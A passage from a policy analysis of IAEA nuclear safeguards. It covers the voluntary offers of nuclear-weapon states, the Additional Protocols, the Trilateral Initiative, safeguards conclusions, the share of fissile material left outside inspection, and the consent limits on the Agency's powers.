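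All four texts also let either party end the agreement on six months' notice. The American text allows this only if the parties have failed to agree on changes that would keep the agreement useful. The others allow it only if, after consultation, one party concludes that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

### What the Additional Protocols add

During the talks on the model Additional Protocol in the 1990s, many non-nuclear-weapon states again asked the United States to accept what it was recommending to them. It agreed to the whole model text, but with a national security exclusion that it alone decides when to use. In his submission to the president, Powell wrote that the United States would keep undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at sites in its civilian programme. He wrote, "The Agency knows and accepts that this will be the case."

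Under the British protocol, by contrast, Britain reports mainly on its dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states: joint research, uranium mined for them, and exports of specified equipment (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2018). The Agency can ask for environmental samples at places it chooses if they would help it detect undeclared activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. If Britain cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the Agency at a nearby place or by other means.

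An inspector who uses the Additional Protocol in Britain is investigating another country. If a government is secretly buying enrichment equipment, the seller's records may reveal the purchase when the buyer's do not. Russia and China also provide information under their protocols, but neither has accepted complementary access, the extra visits that would let inspectors check that information on site.

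### The ten facilities selected in 2024

The 2026 edition of the Hiroshima Report, Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of disarmament and non-proliferation, takes the list for 2024 from the Agency's annual report. The list has ten entries, and the Agency gives only the type of each facility. The French sites below come from a French government body. The others come from earlier official and specialist accounts, so they are less certain.

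| State | Selected in 2024 | Location |
|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | Enrichment at Hanzhong, Shaanxi |
| France | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Marcoule, La Hague, Georges Besse |
| Russia | One store | Angarsk, Siberia |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two stores | Capenhurst, Sellafield |
| United States | One store | Savannah River, South Carolina |

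The amount of inspection work varies a lot between states. The Agency made ten visits to the three French plants in 2024, totalling 61 person-days, while Euratom inspected all of France's civilian sites. Britain's regulator counted 37 Agency inspections in its reporting period.

Cost only partly explains why the list is so short. Safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state are meant to detect when enough material for a first bomb goes missing. The United States already has roughly 80 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, including what it has declared surplus, or about 10,000 significant quantities. Secretly taking 8 kg of lower-grade plutonium from a commercial plant would add 0.01 per cent to that stock, and the United States could also take the material openly. A day of inspection in Nebraska therefore yields much less information about proliferation than a day in a country without nuclear weapons,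 and the Agency has a limited number of inspector-days. The preambles of the American, French, Soviet and Chinese agreements reflect this reasoning, stating that the Agency should spend no more on them than their purpose requires.

However, the American offer required some inspections to serve its purpose. From 1981 to 1988 the Agency selected a different commercial fuel plant and two power reactors about every two years, which spread the burden among American firms. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, for either full inspection or reporting. But the United States had about a hundred power reactors, so covering them all at that rate would have taken about a century.

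### Testing methods and treating competitors alike

The Agency has learned most from the plants that are hardest to inspect, and centrifuge enrichment plants are the clearest example. A plant that makes reactor fuel can be re-piped to make weapon-grade uranium, so inspectors need to see the centrifuge halls, but the centrifuges are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. In the early 1980s the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia worked out a compromise with the Agency and Euratom. Inspectors would make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls each year, following agreed routes.

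The United States put its new centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, on the eligible list in July 1983, and the Agency selected it the following month. Inspectors made unannounced visits there until July 1985, and by then the government had cancelled the project. West Germany and the Netherlands could hardly have called such visits a foreign ploy against their industry when an American plant was subject to them too. The Chinese plant served a similar purpose in the 1990s, because it uses Russian centrifuges, which the Agency had not safeguarded before. The Soviet agreement makes improving safeguards techniques a guiding aim.

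Equal treatment has worked best in western Europe. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German shareholders, enriches uranium at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. The Dutch and German plants must accept IAEA inspection. Without the voluntary offers, the Agency could not inspect Capenhurst or the competing French plant, Georges Besse. It has selected both for inspection, which removes most of the advantage that worried West Germany in 1967.

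Part of that advantage remains elsewhere under the 2024 list. Urenco also runs a large centrifuge plant in New Mexico, which the Agency was not inspecting under the voluntary offer because the only American facility it had selected was a storage facility. It also selected no enrichment plant in Russia, which has more enrichment capacity than any other country. Enrichment plants in both countries meet Australia's test of sensitivity in international competition. The Agency therefore applies full safeguards to a German enrichment plant but few or none to some of its biggest competitors.

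### Plutonium that armies no longer needed

In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under Agency safeguards. Inspectors began checking highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and later at Rocky Flats, Colorado. They also watched American plants dilute surplus highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. In 1998 Britain declared 4.4 tonnes of plutonium surplus, including 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade material, and made it available for international safeguards.

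The United States could withdraw the material on notice, like anything else under its voluntary offer. The legal basis therefore did not support the Clinton government's claim that the programme would show disarmament was irreversible. A seal on a container of weapon-grade plutonium shows only that the owner has not removed the plutonium so far. Diluting enriched uranium is much harder to reverse, because a state would have to enrich it again.

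The Agency also faced a practical limit, because it could measure plutonium from warheads only after its owner had converted it to an unclassified form. The mass, shape and composition of a bomb's plutonium core are classified, and some of the Agency's inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons. Article I of the NPT forbids the five to help such countries make a bomb. Most plutonium from dismantled warheads was still in classified forms, and converting it would take years or decades.

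### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary, Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, and Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, launched what became the Trilateral Initiative. It aimed to solve both problems together by letting the Agency verify material from weapons before it was converted.

To address the legal problem, the three parties drafted a model agreement without the usual right to withdraw material. A state would choose what to submit but could not later take it back for weapons. This was a stricter commitment than any of the five nuclear-weapon states has made under a voluntary offer.

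For the secrecy problem, their engineers developed a method called attribute verification. Ordinary safeguards find out how much plutonium a container holds. This method asks only whether the contents pass a few agreed tests, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The host state places a sealed container inside a measuring machine.
2. A gamma-ray detector establishes whether plutonium is present and compares the amounts of plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. A ratio below 0.1 suggests material from weapons.
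3. A neutron counter measures the neutrons, most of which come from plutonium-240. Together with the ratio, this gives the total mass.
4. A computer compares the mass with an agreed minimum, which was 2 kg in one prototype.
5. Each test ends in a green or a red light. An "information barrier" of shielding and isolated electronics keeps the measurements inside the machine.

If 1,000 containers showed a green light on every test, inspectors would know they held at least 2 tonnes of plutonium close to weapon grade, or 250 significant quantities. They would not know whether a particular warhead's core weighed 2 kg or 4 kg. Each side still had to trust the machine. The host feared hidden transmitters, while the inspectors feared the host had rigged the lights. One remedy was to test the machine on unclassified samples, some of which should pass and some fail.

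American laboratories demonstrated a working system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. In September 2002 the three parties declared the Initiative's task complete, and neither the United States nor Russia went on to sign the model agreement. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov demonstrated another working system in 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended.

Several things seem to have stopped them. The parties had never settled how much material each country would submit, and neither country wanted to go first without knowing what the other would do. Nobody had agreed who would pay for decades of inspection. The officials who had started the work had left office, and the Bush and Putin governments had less interest in verifying disarmament. The arms treaty they signed in May 2002 had no inspection system of its own. Methods for uranium were less advanced than those for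 plutonium, but the machines already worked well enough for a trial on plutonium in one store in each country. Neither government was willing to give up its right to take the material back.

The scheme's planners had two stores in mind. The American one, a converted reactor building at Savannah River, is under the ordinary voluntary offer and is the only American entry for 2024. The United States helped pay for the Russian one, at Mayak in the Urals, but the Agency has never inspected it.

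### How well "symbolic" fits

Diplomats and analysts often call the voluntary offers symbolic. As a check on arsenals, they are barely even symbolic, because the states can withdraw material from safeguards. But Johnson's aim was to share the burden of safeguards, so whether the label fits depends on how much of that burden each state took on.

It fits Russia best. The store at Angarsk holds low-enriched uranium as a reserve for foreign reactor operators, and the uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. Inspecting the store places almost no burden on Russia and gives the Agency little information it could not get elsewhere. The American store does hold plutonium that could go into weapons, but it is a government site. Inspectors now rarely visit the commercial firms whose advantage alarmed Japan and West Germany.

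The label does not fit La Hague and Capenhurst well. Their operators work under the Agency's accounting and inspection, as their competitors in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan do, although the British and French governments could have spared them most of that burden. West Germany and Japan joined the NPT before any inspections had taken place under the offers, so the small size of today's programme does not prove that the offers failed. But joining that early meant that the two countries accepted permanent legal duties in return for a promise whose extent would depend on later decisions by the nuclear-weapon states and on the Agency's budget.

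## How much is covered and what the Agency can conclude

The IAEA's short annual Safeguards Statement covers Germany and Japan alongside the eight states with lighter obligations. Nearly every country receives a favourable result, usually a finding of what "remained in peaceful activities", but what the finding covers depends on the state's agreement.

### What the IAEA concludes for each group

The Agency bases every conclusion on a search for signs of cheating. If inspectors and analysts find none, the Agency's staff conclude that the material in question stayed in peaceful use. The strength of that conclusion depends on where the inspectors and analysts were able to look.

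The IAEA concludes that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the Agency must first find no sign that the state diverted declared material, used declared plants for undeclared work, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere. Analysts compare the state's reports with inspection results, published information and information from third parties. Reaching this "broader conclusion" can take many years. Morocco's protocol took effect in April 2011, and the Agency first drew the conclusion for Morocco in its statement for 2024. The Agency can then usually inspect a state's declared sites less often, because it has more reason to believe that there are no hidden ones.

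A state can also lose the broader conclusion. The IAEA has not drawn it for Ukraine since 2020, which the EEAS attributes to conditions outside Ukraine's control that keep inspectors from some of the declared material. The conclusion concerns what a state did with its nuclear material in a given year, so it would be a poor guide to how fast a future government could build a weapon. Japan receives it although it had 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home at the end of 2024, more than 1,000 significant quantities.

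For other states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA concludes only that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities, either because it has not finished its evaluation or because the state has no Additional Protocol. In 2023 this group included Syria, although the Agency still thought it very likely that a building destroyed there in 2007 was a reactor that Syria should have declared. It also included Iran, where the Agency could not give assurance that the nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful because safeguards questions remained unresolved. Brazil and Argentina received the same conclusion, so the conclusion alone does not show which states the Agency has doubts about.

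For India, Pakistan and Israel, the conclusion covers nuclear material, facilities and other items "to which safeguards had been applied". The Agency found no sign that these states had diverted listed material or misused listed plants. In Israel, the safeguarded items are the Soreq research reactor and little else. Suppliers can use the conclusion to check whether their reactors and fuel are still in peaceful use, which is what these agreements were written to establish.

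For the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA concludes that the material it safeguarded in selected facilities either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards "as provided for in the agreements". A state could therefore withdraw all its material from safeguards, with proper notice, and the IAEA could still draw this conclusion. In its 2023 statement, the IAEA reported no withdrawals from selected facilities in France, Russia or Britain. It did not report the same for China or the United States, so at least one of them presumably withdrew some material, though not necessarily for weapons.

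### The results for 2024 and 2025

The IAEA drew conclusions for 179 of 190 states in 2025, compared with 175 of 190 in 2024. The 2024 figures come from the IAEA, and the 2025 figures come from El Balad's report of the IAEA's announcement, with Israel added.

| What the IAEA concluded had remained in peaceful activities | States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material | Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | 75 |
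| Declared nuclear material | Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | 63 |
| Declared nuclear material | Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | 32 |
| Part of the declared nuclear material | Iran | – | 1 |
| Items to which safeguards had been applied | India, Pakistan, Israel | 3 | 3 |
| Material in selected facilities, unless withdrawn under the agreement | Five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | 5 |
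| No conclusion | Original small quantities protocol | 15 | 11 |

The row for Iran in 2025 is an inference. The other groups with a conclusion total 178 states, and Iran, which the Agency discussed separately, is the only state left that could bring the total to 179. The Agency could reach no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several plants, because inspectors lost access to those plants in June 2025. In 2024, Iran was in the group whose conclusion covered declared material only.

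The totals also changed because the Agency changed its practice. For 2023 it drew conclusions for all 189 states where it applied safeguards, including Saudi Arabia and 20 others whose small quantities protocols suspended most of the Agency's right to check. From 2024 it stopped drawing conclusions for such states, and the number fell to 175. It rose to 179 in 2025 because four more states amended their protocols.

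Under the new practice, exempt states can, oddly, get a favourable conclusion more easily than states that have promised more. In 2025 the Agency drew no conclusion for Samoa or Bhutan, which have practically no nuclear material, but it drew a favourable one for Israel. Samoa has promised to put all its material under safeguards, and the Agency cannot confirm that without the right to inspect. Israel has promised this only for listed items, which the Agency can check.

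### Why a clean result reveals little about weapons

A clean result is useful evidence only if inspectors would be less likely to report one when a state is cheating. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a non-nuclear-weapon state is secretly working on a bomb. The analyst also thinks inspectors with an Additional Protocol would notice such work half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the Agency then finds nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 5 per cent (0.05 / 0.95).

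Now suppose the analyst thinks it 60 per cent likely that Pakistan's reactors at Khushab made more weapon-grade plutonium this year than last. Inspectors never go to Khushab, so they would report the same clean result whether output rose or fell, and the estimate should stay at 60 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a clean result should leave any starting estimate unchanged when inspectors cannot visit the plant.

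A clean finding is still fairly good evidence that Pakistan sent none of the plutonium from its inspected power reactors to weapons, and those reactors produce more than nine-tenths of the country's plutonium. The same finding is weaker evidence in the nuclear-weapon states, because they may withdraw material from safeguards.

### Where the inspectors go

In 2024 the Agency carried out more than 3,150 verifications at over 1,380 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's annual report. Ten of these were selected facilities in the nuclear-weapon states, the same number as in 2023, according to *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, a summary by Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA. About 40 were in India, Pakistan and Israel, counting the listed plants in India and the reactors in the other two. The remaining 1,330 or so, or 96 per cent, were in states with comprehensive agreements. Yet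 the five nuclear-weapon states run more than half of the world's power reactors, and the Agency had selected only one of those reactors, in China.

Inspection effort is spread in much the same way. The ten visits to France and 37 inspections in Britain made up about 1.5 per cent of all verifications, and the two countries had six of the ten selected facilities. If each of the other four facilities needed as much work, the group's share would be about 2.5 per cent. Inspectors worldwide spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is under five days per verification, including travel and rest. Verification cost the Agency about €190 million that year, of which €28 million came from outside its regular budget.

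This suits the aim of preventing a first bomb, but it leaves most of the material that could go into bombs unchecked.

### Who holds the bomb material

The best public estimates of the world's fissile material come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) estimates that at the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium not yet used in a reactor and about 570 tonnes of plutonium separated from spent fuel.

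Only 0.6 per cent of the uranium is under safeguards. This consists of about 4 tonnes in non-nuclear-weapon states and 3.8 tonnes that France has declared civilian. By most estimates, Russia and the United States hold more than nine-tenths of the rest. A larger share of the plutonium is covered, mainly because of France and Japan.

| Owner | Separated plutonium, tonnes | Under IAEA or Euratom safeguards | Outside |
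|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| France | 105 | 99 | 6 |
| United States | 88 | 3 | 85 |
| Non-nuclear-weapon states | 47 | 47 | 0 |
| India | 11 | 0.4 | 10 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Under 1 each | 0 | Under 1 each |
| World | 570 | 150 | 420 |

The table's rows are approximate because they add each state's military and civilian stocks. For Russian plutonium that is not available for weapons, the table uses 106.1 tonnes. IPFM gives 116.1, but the parts it lists add up to 106.1, and only that figure fits its world total. The table also counts 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium as outside safeguards. A 1997 agreement lets American monitors check this material, but they probably no longer do.

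Safeguards cover about 157 of the world's 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material, leaving roughly 91 per cent outside them. Counting by weight overstates the importance of the uranium, because a bomb needs more uranium than plutonium. If the uranium is on average 90 per cent enriched, the total is about 116,000 significant quantities, of which 97,000, or 84 per cent, are outside safeguards.

Two choices about what counts as safeguarded affect the result more than any arithmetic error. IPFM lists France's 99 tonnes of plutonium as under the safeguards of Euratom, whose inspectors work for the European Union. Without that plutonium and France's civilian uranium, IAEA safeguards cover only 54 tonnes, or 3 per cent of the total by weight. IPFM also counts none of Britain's own plutonium as safeguarded, although the Agency inspects two British stores and Britain keeps nearly all its plutonium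 at Sellafield. If all 117 tonnes of Britain's civilian plutonium were under safeguards, the share of the total outside safeguards would fall from 91 to 85 per cent.

Only the American and British military stock figures come from official data, and IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* warns that the estimates for other countries often have large margins of error. The overall share outside safeguards is less sensitive to these errors. If Russia had 120 tonnes less highly enriched uranium than IPFM assumes, the share would still be 91 per cent.

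The five nuclear-weapon states own about 97 per cent of the unsafeguarded plutonium. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea own the other 12 tonnes or so, most of it Indian power-reactor plutonium intended for breeder fuel. The NPT's exemption for the nuclear-weapon states accounts for far more unsafeguarded material than the absence of India, Pakistan and Israel from the treaty, though those three get much of the criticism.

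### Promises that nobody checks

Much of the material outside safeguards is not in the weapons programmes. IPFM estimates that 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. That leaves more than 400 tonnes outside both the weapons programmes and safeguards, including submarine fuel, civilian plutonium and military material declared surplus. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that, of the 379 tonnes of plutonium governments had declared civilian by the end of 2024, 232 tonnes were covered by various promises not to use it for military purposes rather than by international safeguards.

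Some of these promises and plans have weakened. In May 2025 the United States stopped its programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium and offered the material to industry. Most of the American surplus is still in the form of weapon components. In October 2025 Russia formally withdrew from an agreement with the United States on disposing of such plutonium. France has said that it will use material from warheads it dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary. China has not reported its civilian plutonium since the end of 2016, when it had 41 kg. None of these governments has to let an inspector check what it does with this material.

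### Counting states and counting tonnes

The IAEA applies comprehensive safeguards in 182 of 190 states, or 96 per cent. Those states own about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium and 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or 3 per cent of the world's weapon-usable material. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of the plutonium but keeps 35.8 tonnes of that in Britain and France, where it was separated. Only about 13 tonnes of weapon-usable material, or 0.7 per cent of the world total, is inside the 182 states.

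The two measures differ mainly because the NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only of states that renounce nuclear weapons, and governments made most of the world's highly enriched uranium and much of its plutonium for weapons. More than half of the 182 states also have little or no nuclear material, so each new agreement with a country like Guinea raises the share of states covered but barely changes the share of material covered.

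The share under safeguards also looks much higher than 3 per cent in the Agency's own accounts in significant quantities, because they include low-enriched uranium and the plutonium still inside spent fuel. A large power reactor discharges about 200 kg of plutonium a year in its fuel, or 25 significant quantities, so South Korea has thousands of significant quantities without having separated any plutonium. Safeguards on spent fuel matter because a state could build a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, but that plutonium would take much more work to turn into a bomb than the metal in a Russian or American store.

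The 182 states hold little bomb material partly because of safeguards. A government that must account for every kilogram has less to gain from separating plutonium it does not need. Cost and alliances also kept many countries from making such material, and nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Counting states is a reasonable way to judge how well the system prevents new nuclear powers, but tonnage is a better measure of how much of the world's bomb material an inspector could find missing. Most of the world's bomb material belongs to governments that accept inspection only where they choose to offer it.

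## How consent limits the Agency, and regimes without exempt states

The Agency cannot close that gap by working harder, because each of its powers comes from an agreement that a government signed, and the eight exempt states have granted it few. Consent also limits the Agency in the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards, as a dispute with North Korea showed in 1993.

### From a suspicious sample to the Security Council

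North Korea's comprehensive agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of separation, so North Korea might have had undeclared plutonium. American satellite photographs then showed two hidden sites that probably held waste from the separation. By testing the waste, the Agency could have estimated how much plutonium was missing from the declaration.

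North Korea had declared neither site, so routine inspections did not cover them. The model agreement allows special inspections at other places, but only with the state's consent. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that the visit is essential and urgent and call on the state to permit it. The Board did so in February 1993. North Korea said the sites were military, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions and had a veto. In May the Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to comply but set no penalty, and the special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

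The same suspicion about an unlisted site in India or Pakistan would not even have reached the Board, because the state would not have broken any promise.

### Who votes and who pays

Powerful states have the most influence over the later steps. Under Article VI of the Statute, in the NPT Briefing Book, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from each of eight regions that has none of the ten. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, counts 13 such seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and they cannot immediately run again for the same kind of seat.

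The five nuclear-weapon states and India have held designated seats on the Board for decades, so six of the eight exempt states help decide how strictly the Agency treats other states. They do not control the Board, because countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada also hold designated seats and most decisions need only a simple majority, with no veto.

The Board needs a two-thirds majority to pass the budget. If all 35 members vote, that is 24 votes, so any 12 members can block it, and the designated members could do so on their own. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, can only approve the Board's budget or send it back with recommendations. From the mid-1980s until 2003, governments allowed the regular budget almost no growth beyond inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards increased several times over.

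Only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force against a state that breaks its agreement. Between 1991 and 2011 the Board reported six countries to the Council.

| State | Year | Reason for the report | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret enrichment and weapons work | Demanded unrestricted access, having already imposed inspections after the Gulf War |
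| Romania | 1992 | A small plutonium experiment under the former regime, which the new government disclosed | Nothing; the report was for information |
| North Korea | 1993 | Refusal of access | Asked it to comply |
| Libya | 2004 | A secret programme that it had agreed to give up | Welcomed the decision |
| Iran | 2006 | Years of undeclared nuclear work | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | A destroyed building that was very likely a reactor | Nothing |

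All six states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and none had a veto in the Security Council. The Syrian case made little progress because Russia and China voted against the report in the Board and opposed action in the Security Council.

Agency inspectors could do more in Iraq, where the Security Council gave them powers that did not depend on the state's goodwill. Resolution 687 of April 1991 made intrusive inspection a condition of the ceasefire, and Agency teams could go anywhere, seize documents and destroy equipment. In 1992 they demolished buildings at Al Atheer, the main weapons design site, and by February 1994 they had removed all the weapon-usable material they knew of. Iraq had formally accepted the resolution, but only after losing a war, and no government has accepted such terms in an ordinary safeguards agreement.

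### How the Agency's powers grew after Iraq

Before the war, Agency inspectors had checked reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, about twice a year. The rules gave them no routine right to enter nearby buildings where Iraqi scientists were doing undeclared work.

The Agency first looked for powers it already had. Comprehensive agreements require safeguards on all of a state's nuclear material, and the Board confirmed that this includes material the state has hidden. The Board therefore reaffirmed the right to ask for special inspections and told states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. The Agency also began using satellite images and intelligence from member governments, and taking environmental samples at places its inspectors could already visit. Swabs in Iraq had shown that specks of uranium on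 a wall can reveal an enrichment programme.

Other measures required new consent. According to a 2002 IAEA brochure, a state that wants an Additional Protocol tells the Agency, the Board approves the text, both sides sign, and the state completes any approval that its own law requires. In September 2002, five years after the Board adopted the model, only 27 states were applying a protocol. The Agency could rule out undeclared activities in nine states for 2001, compared with 75 in 2025.

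A state can also stop cooperating. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. It stopped in February 2006, after the Board voted to report Iran to the Council. It resumed in January 2016 under a nuclear deal with six powers, then stopped again in February 2021. Iran claimed it was free to stop because it had never brought the protocol into force.

The Agency also began planning inspections around each state's quickest routes to a bomb, which changed how it uses the powers it already has. It classes a route of two years or less as near-term and one of five years or more as long-term. Russia and several other governments objected in 2012–14 that the approach would let the Agency judge states on intelligence or politics. The Secretariat responded with a long explanatory document and promised to use only the powers that each agreement already gave it. By mid-2025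 it had applied the latest version of the method to 45 states, none of them exempt.

After 1991 most states agreed to a wider mandate, although the rule of consent had not changed. This suggests that consent alone had not kept the mandate narrow. Many states had no weapons work to hide, and some had commercial reasons to accept. In 2005 Australia made the Additional Protocol a condition of its uranium sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol, or a regional equivalent, a condition for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

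Exempt states faced much weaker pressure. India promised a protocol in exchange for access to the nuclear market, but the suppliers let it write one that added a single new duty, and Australia later agreed to sell it uranium. The five nuclear-weapon states wrote their own protocols, and the Agency still selects only a small number of facilities there. Any state can refuse to give the Agency new powers, but how many do so depends on what they would lose by refusing.

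### A measurable target and a small budget

The mandate is also narrow for a technical reason. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a ledger, so governments could agree on what counts as a discrepancy. Suspicious behaviour by a physicist or a factory is much harder to define. That probably explains why the Agency's authority weakens where there is no nuclear material. Lawyers still dispute how far it may investigate work on explosives or warhead design. In 2015 the Agency wanted to examine a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected explosives tests. Iranian technicians took the samples while the Agency watched by camera.

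The nature of what is being inspected limits what inspectors can check, but it does not explain why they check it in some countries and not others. Plutonium is the same material in Russia as in Japan, and the Trilateral Initiative even produced a way to check plutonium from warheads without revealing their design.

The Agency's budget explains part of the difference between countries. A government that offers 200 plants can expect inspectors at only a few. The budget also limits what new methods can achieve. Under the refined approach, the Agency moved inspectors to where they mattered more without adding any. The IAEA reports that the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of the 45 states, consistent with the requirement to stay within existing resources.

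But the budget reflects what governments are willing to pay. Campaigners estimate that the nuclear-armed states spent about $91 billion on their arsenals in 2023, more than 400 times what the Agency spent on verification. Governments could easily have afforded to double the verification budget, but that would not have given inspectors a right to enter Dimona or Khushab.

### Two rivals with a common interest

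The interests of the strongest states explain the pattern better. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, combines two older accounts of the NPT. One treats it as a cartel that the superpowers forced on other states, and the other as a bargain in which other states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament.

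Coe and Vaynman argue that the nonproliferation regime needed both willing compliance and enforcement. Most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few wanted nuclear weapons anyway and had to be stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage this because there were so few, but only if both took part. Otherwise one would spend effort restraining its friends while the other armed its own.

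Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that when a superpower lets a friend get the bomb, it gains 3 points against its rival, who loses 3, but it also loses 2 points of influence over the friend, who no longer needs its protection. If only one superpower does this, it gains 1 point overall and its rival loses 3. If both do, their gains against each other cancel out and each loses 2. If neither does, both stay at zero. Each has a reason to let its friends get the bomb whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

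Whether the deal is worth enforcing depends on how much influence a superpower loses when an ally gets nuclear weapons. Suppose each superpower loses 1 point by policing everyone else. If a nuclear-armed ally would reduce its influence by only half a point, the deal is not worth enforcing. If the loss would be 2 points, it is. Coe and Vaynman argue that the loss grew in something like this way in the 1960s, after France and China became nuclear powers and more troublesome allies. They call the result collusion because the superpowers reached the understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

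Their evidence comes from the treaty's negotiation and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with it. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Coe adds that an American government committee, set up after China's first nuclear test in 1964, concluded that the United States needed Soviet help to stop the spread of the bomb. He also reports that from the mid-1960s Washington opposed every country it suspected of wanting the bomb, including its friends. The Soviet Union sometimes helped directly. In August 1977 it warned Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to test.

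Scholars have challenged the account of why the superpowers changed course. In the same roundtable, the political scientist Nicholas Miller replies that China's test led to the treaty but that there is little evidence France's did. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article for Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American cities, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany, and cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

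These objections concern the origins of the deal more than its existence, but the diplomat's remark also shows the deal's limits. The superpowers cooperated most reliably against the countries they feared most, and were more lenient with others when they had more urgent aims. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India could balance China. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and President Carter's defence secretary said Washington would set aside its objections to the Pakistani programme for the time being. Collusion therefore explains quite well why West Germany and Japan had to accept comprehensive safeguards and the superpowers did not, but it explains the position of India, Pakistan and Israel less well, because strategic ties often protected them from the full pressure.

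The theory also helps explain why the Agency never gained enforcement powers. The superpowers could punish states themselves, and they had little reason to give that power to an organisation that might use it against them. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that the American threat of sanctions worked mainly by deterring states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Since the late 1970s, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have started one. The Agency's record at Japanese and South Korean plants is therefore partly due to American pressure outside the safeguards agreements.

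That pressure may be weakening. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that the regime relied on. If they are right, consent will limit the Agency more, because fewer states will face consequences for refusing.

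### Chemical weapons: the same duties for everyone

Other security treaties have bound strong states too. The table compares what their inspectors could check with the coverage under the NPT.

| Treaty | Who must accept inspection | What inspectors could check | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Non-nuclear-weapon states | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Arsenals, and civilian plants that the five do not offer |
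| Chemical Weapons Convention | All 193 members | Declared stocks and industry, and any other site if a member asks | In practice, whatever a state hides |
| Euratom Treaty | All members, including France | All civilian nuclear material | Material for defence |
| New START | United States and Russia | Deployed long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Stored warheads, short-range weapons, bomb material |

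The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives no member special privileges. Every member must declare any chemical weapons it has and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which governments modelled on the IAEA. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of which belonged to Russia or the United States. The final deadline for destruction was 2012, but Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

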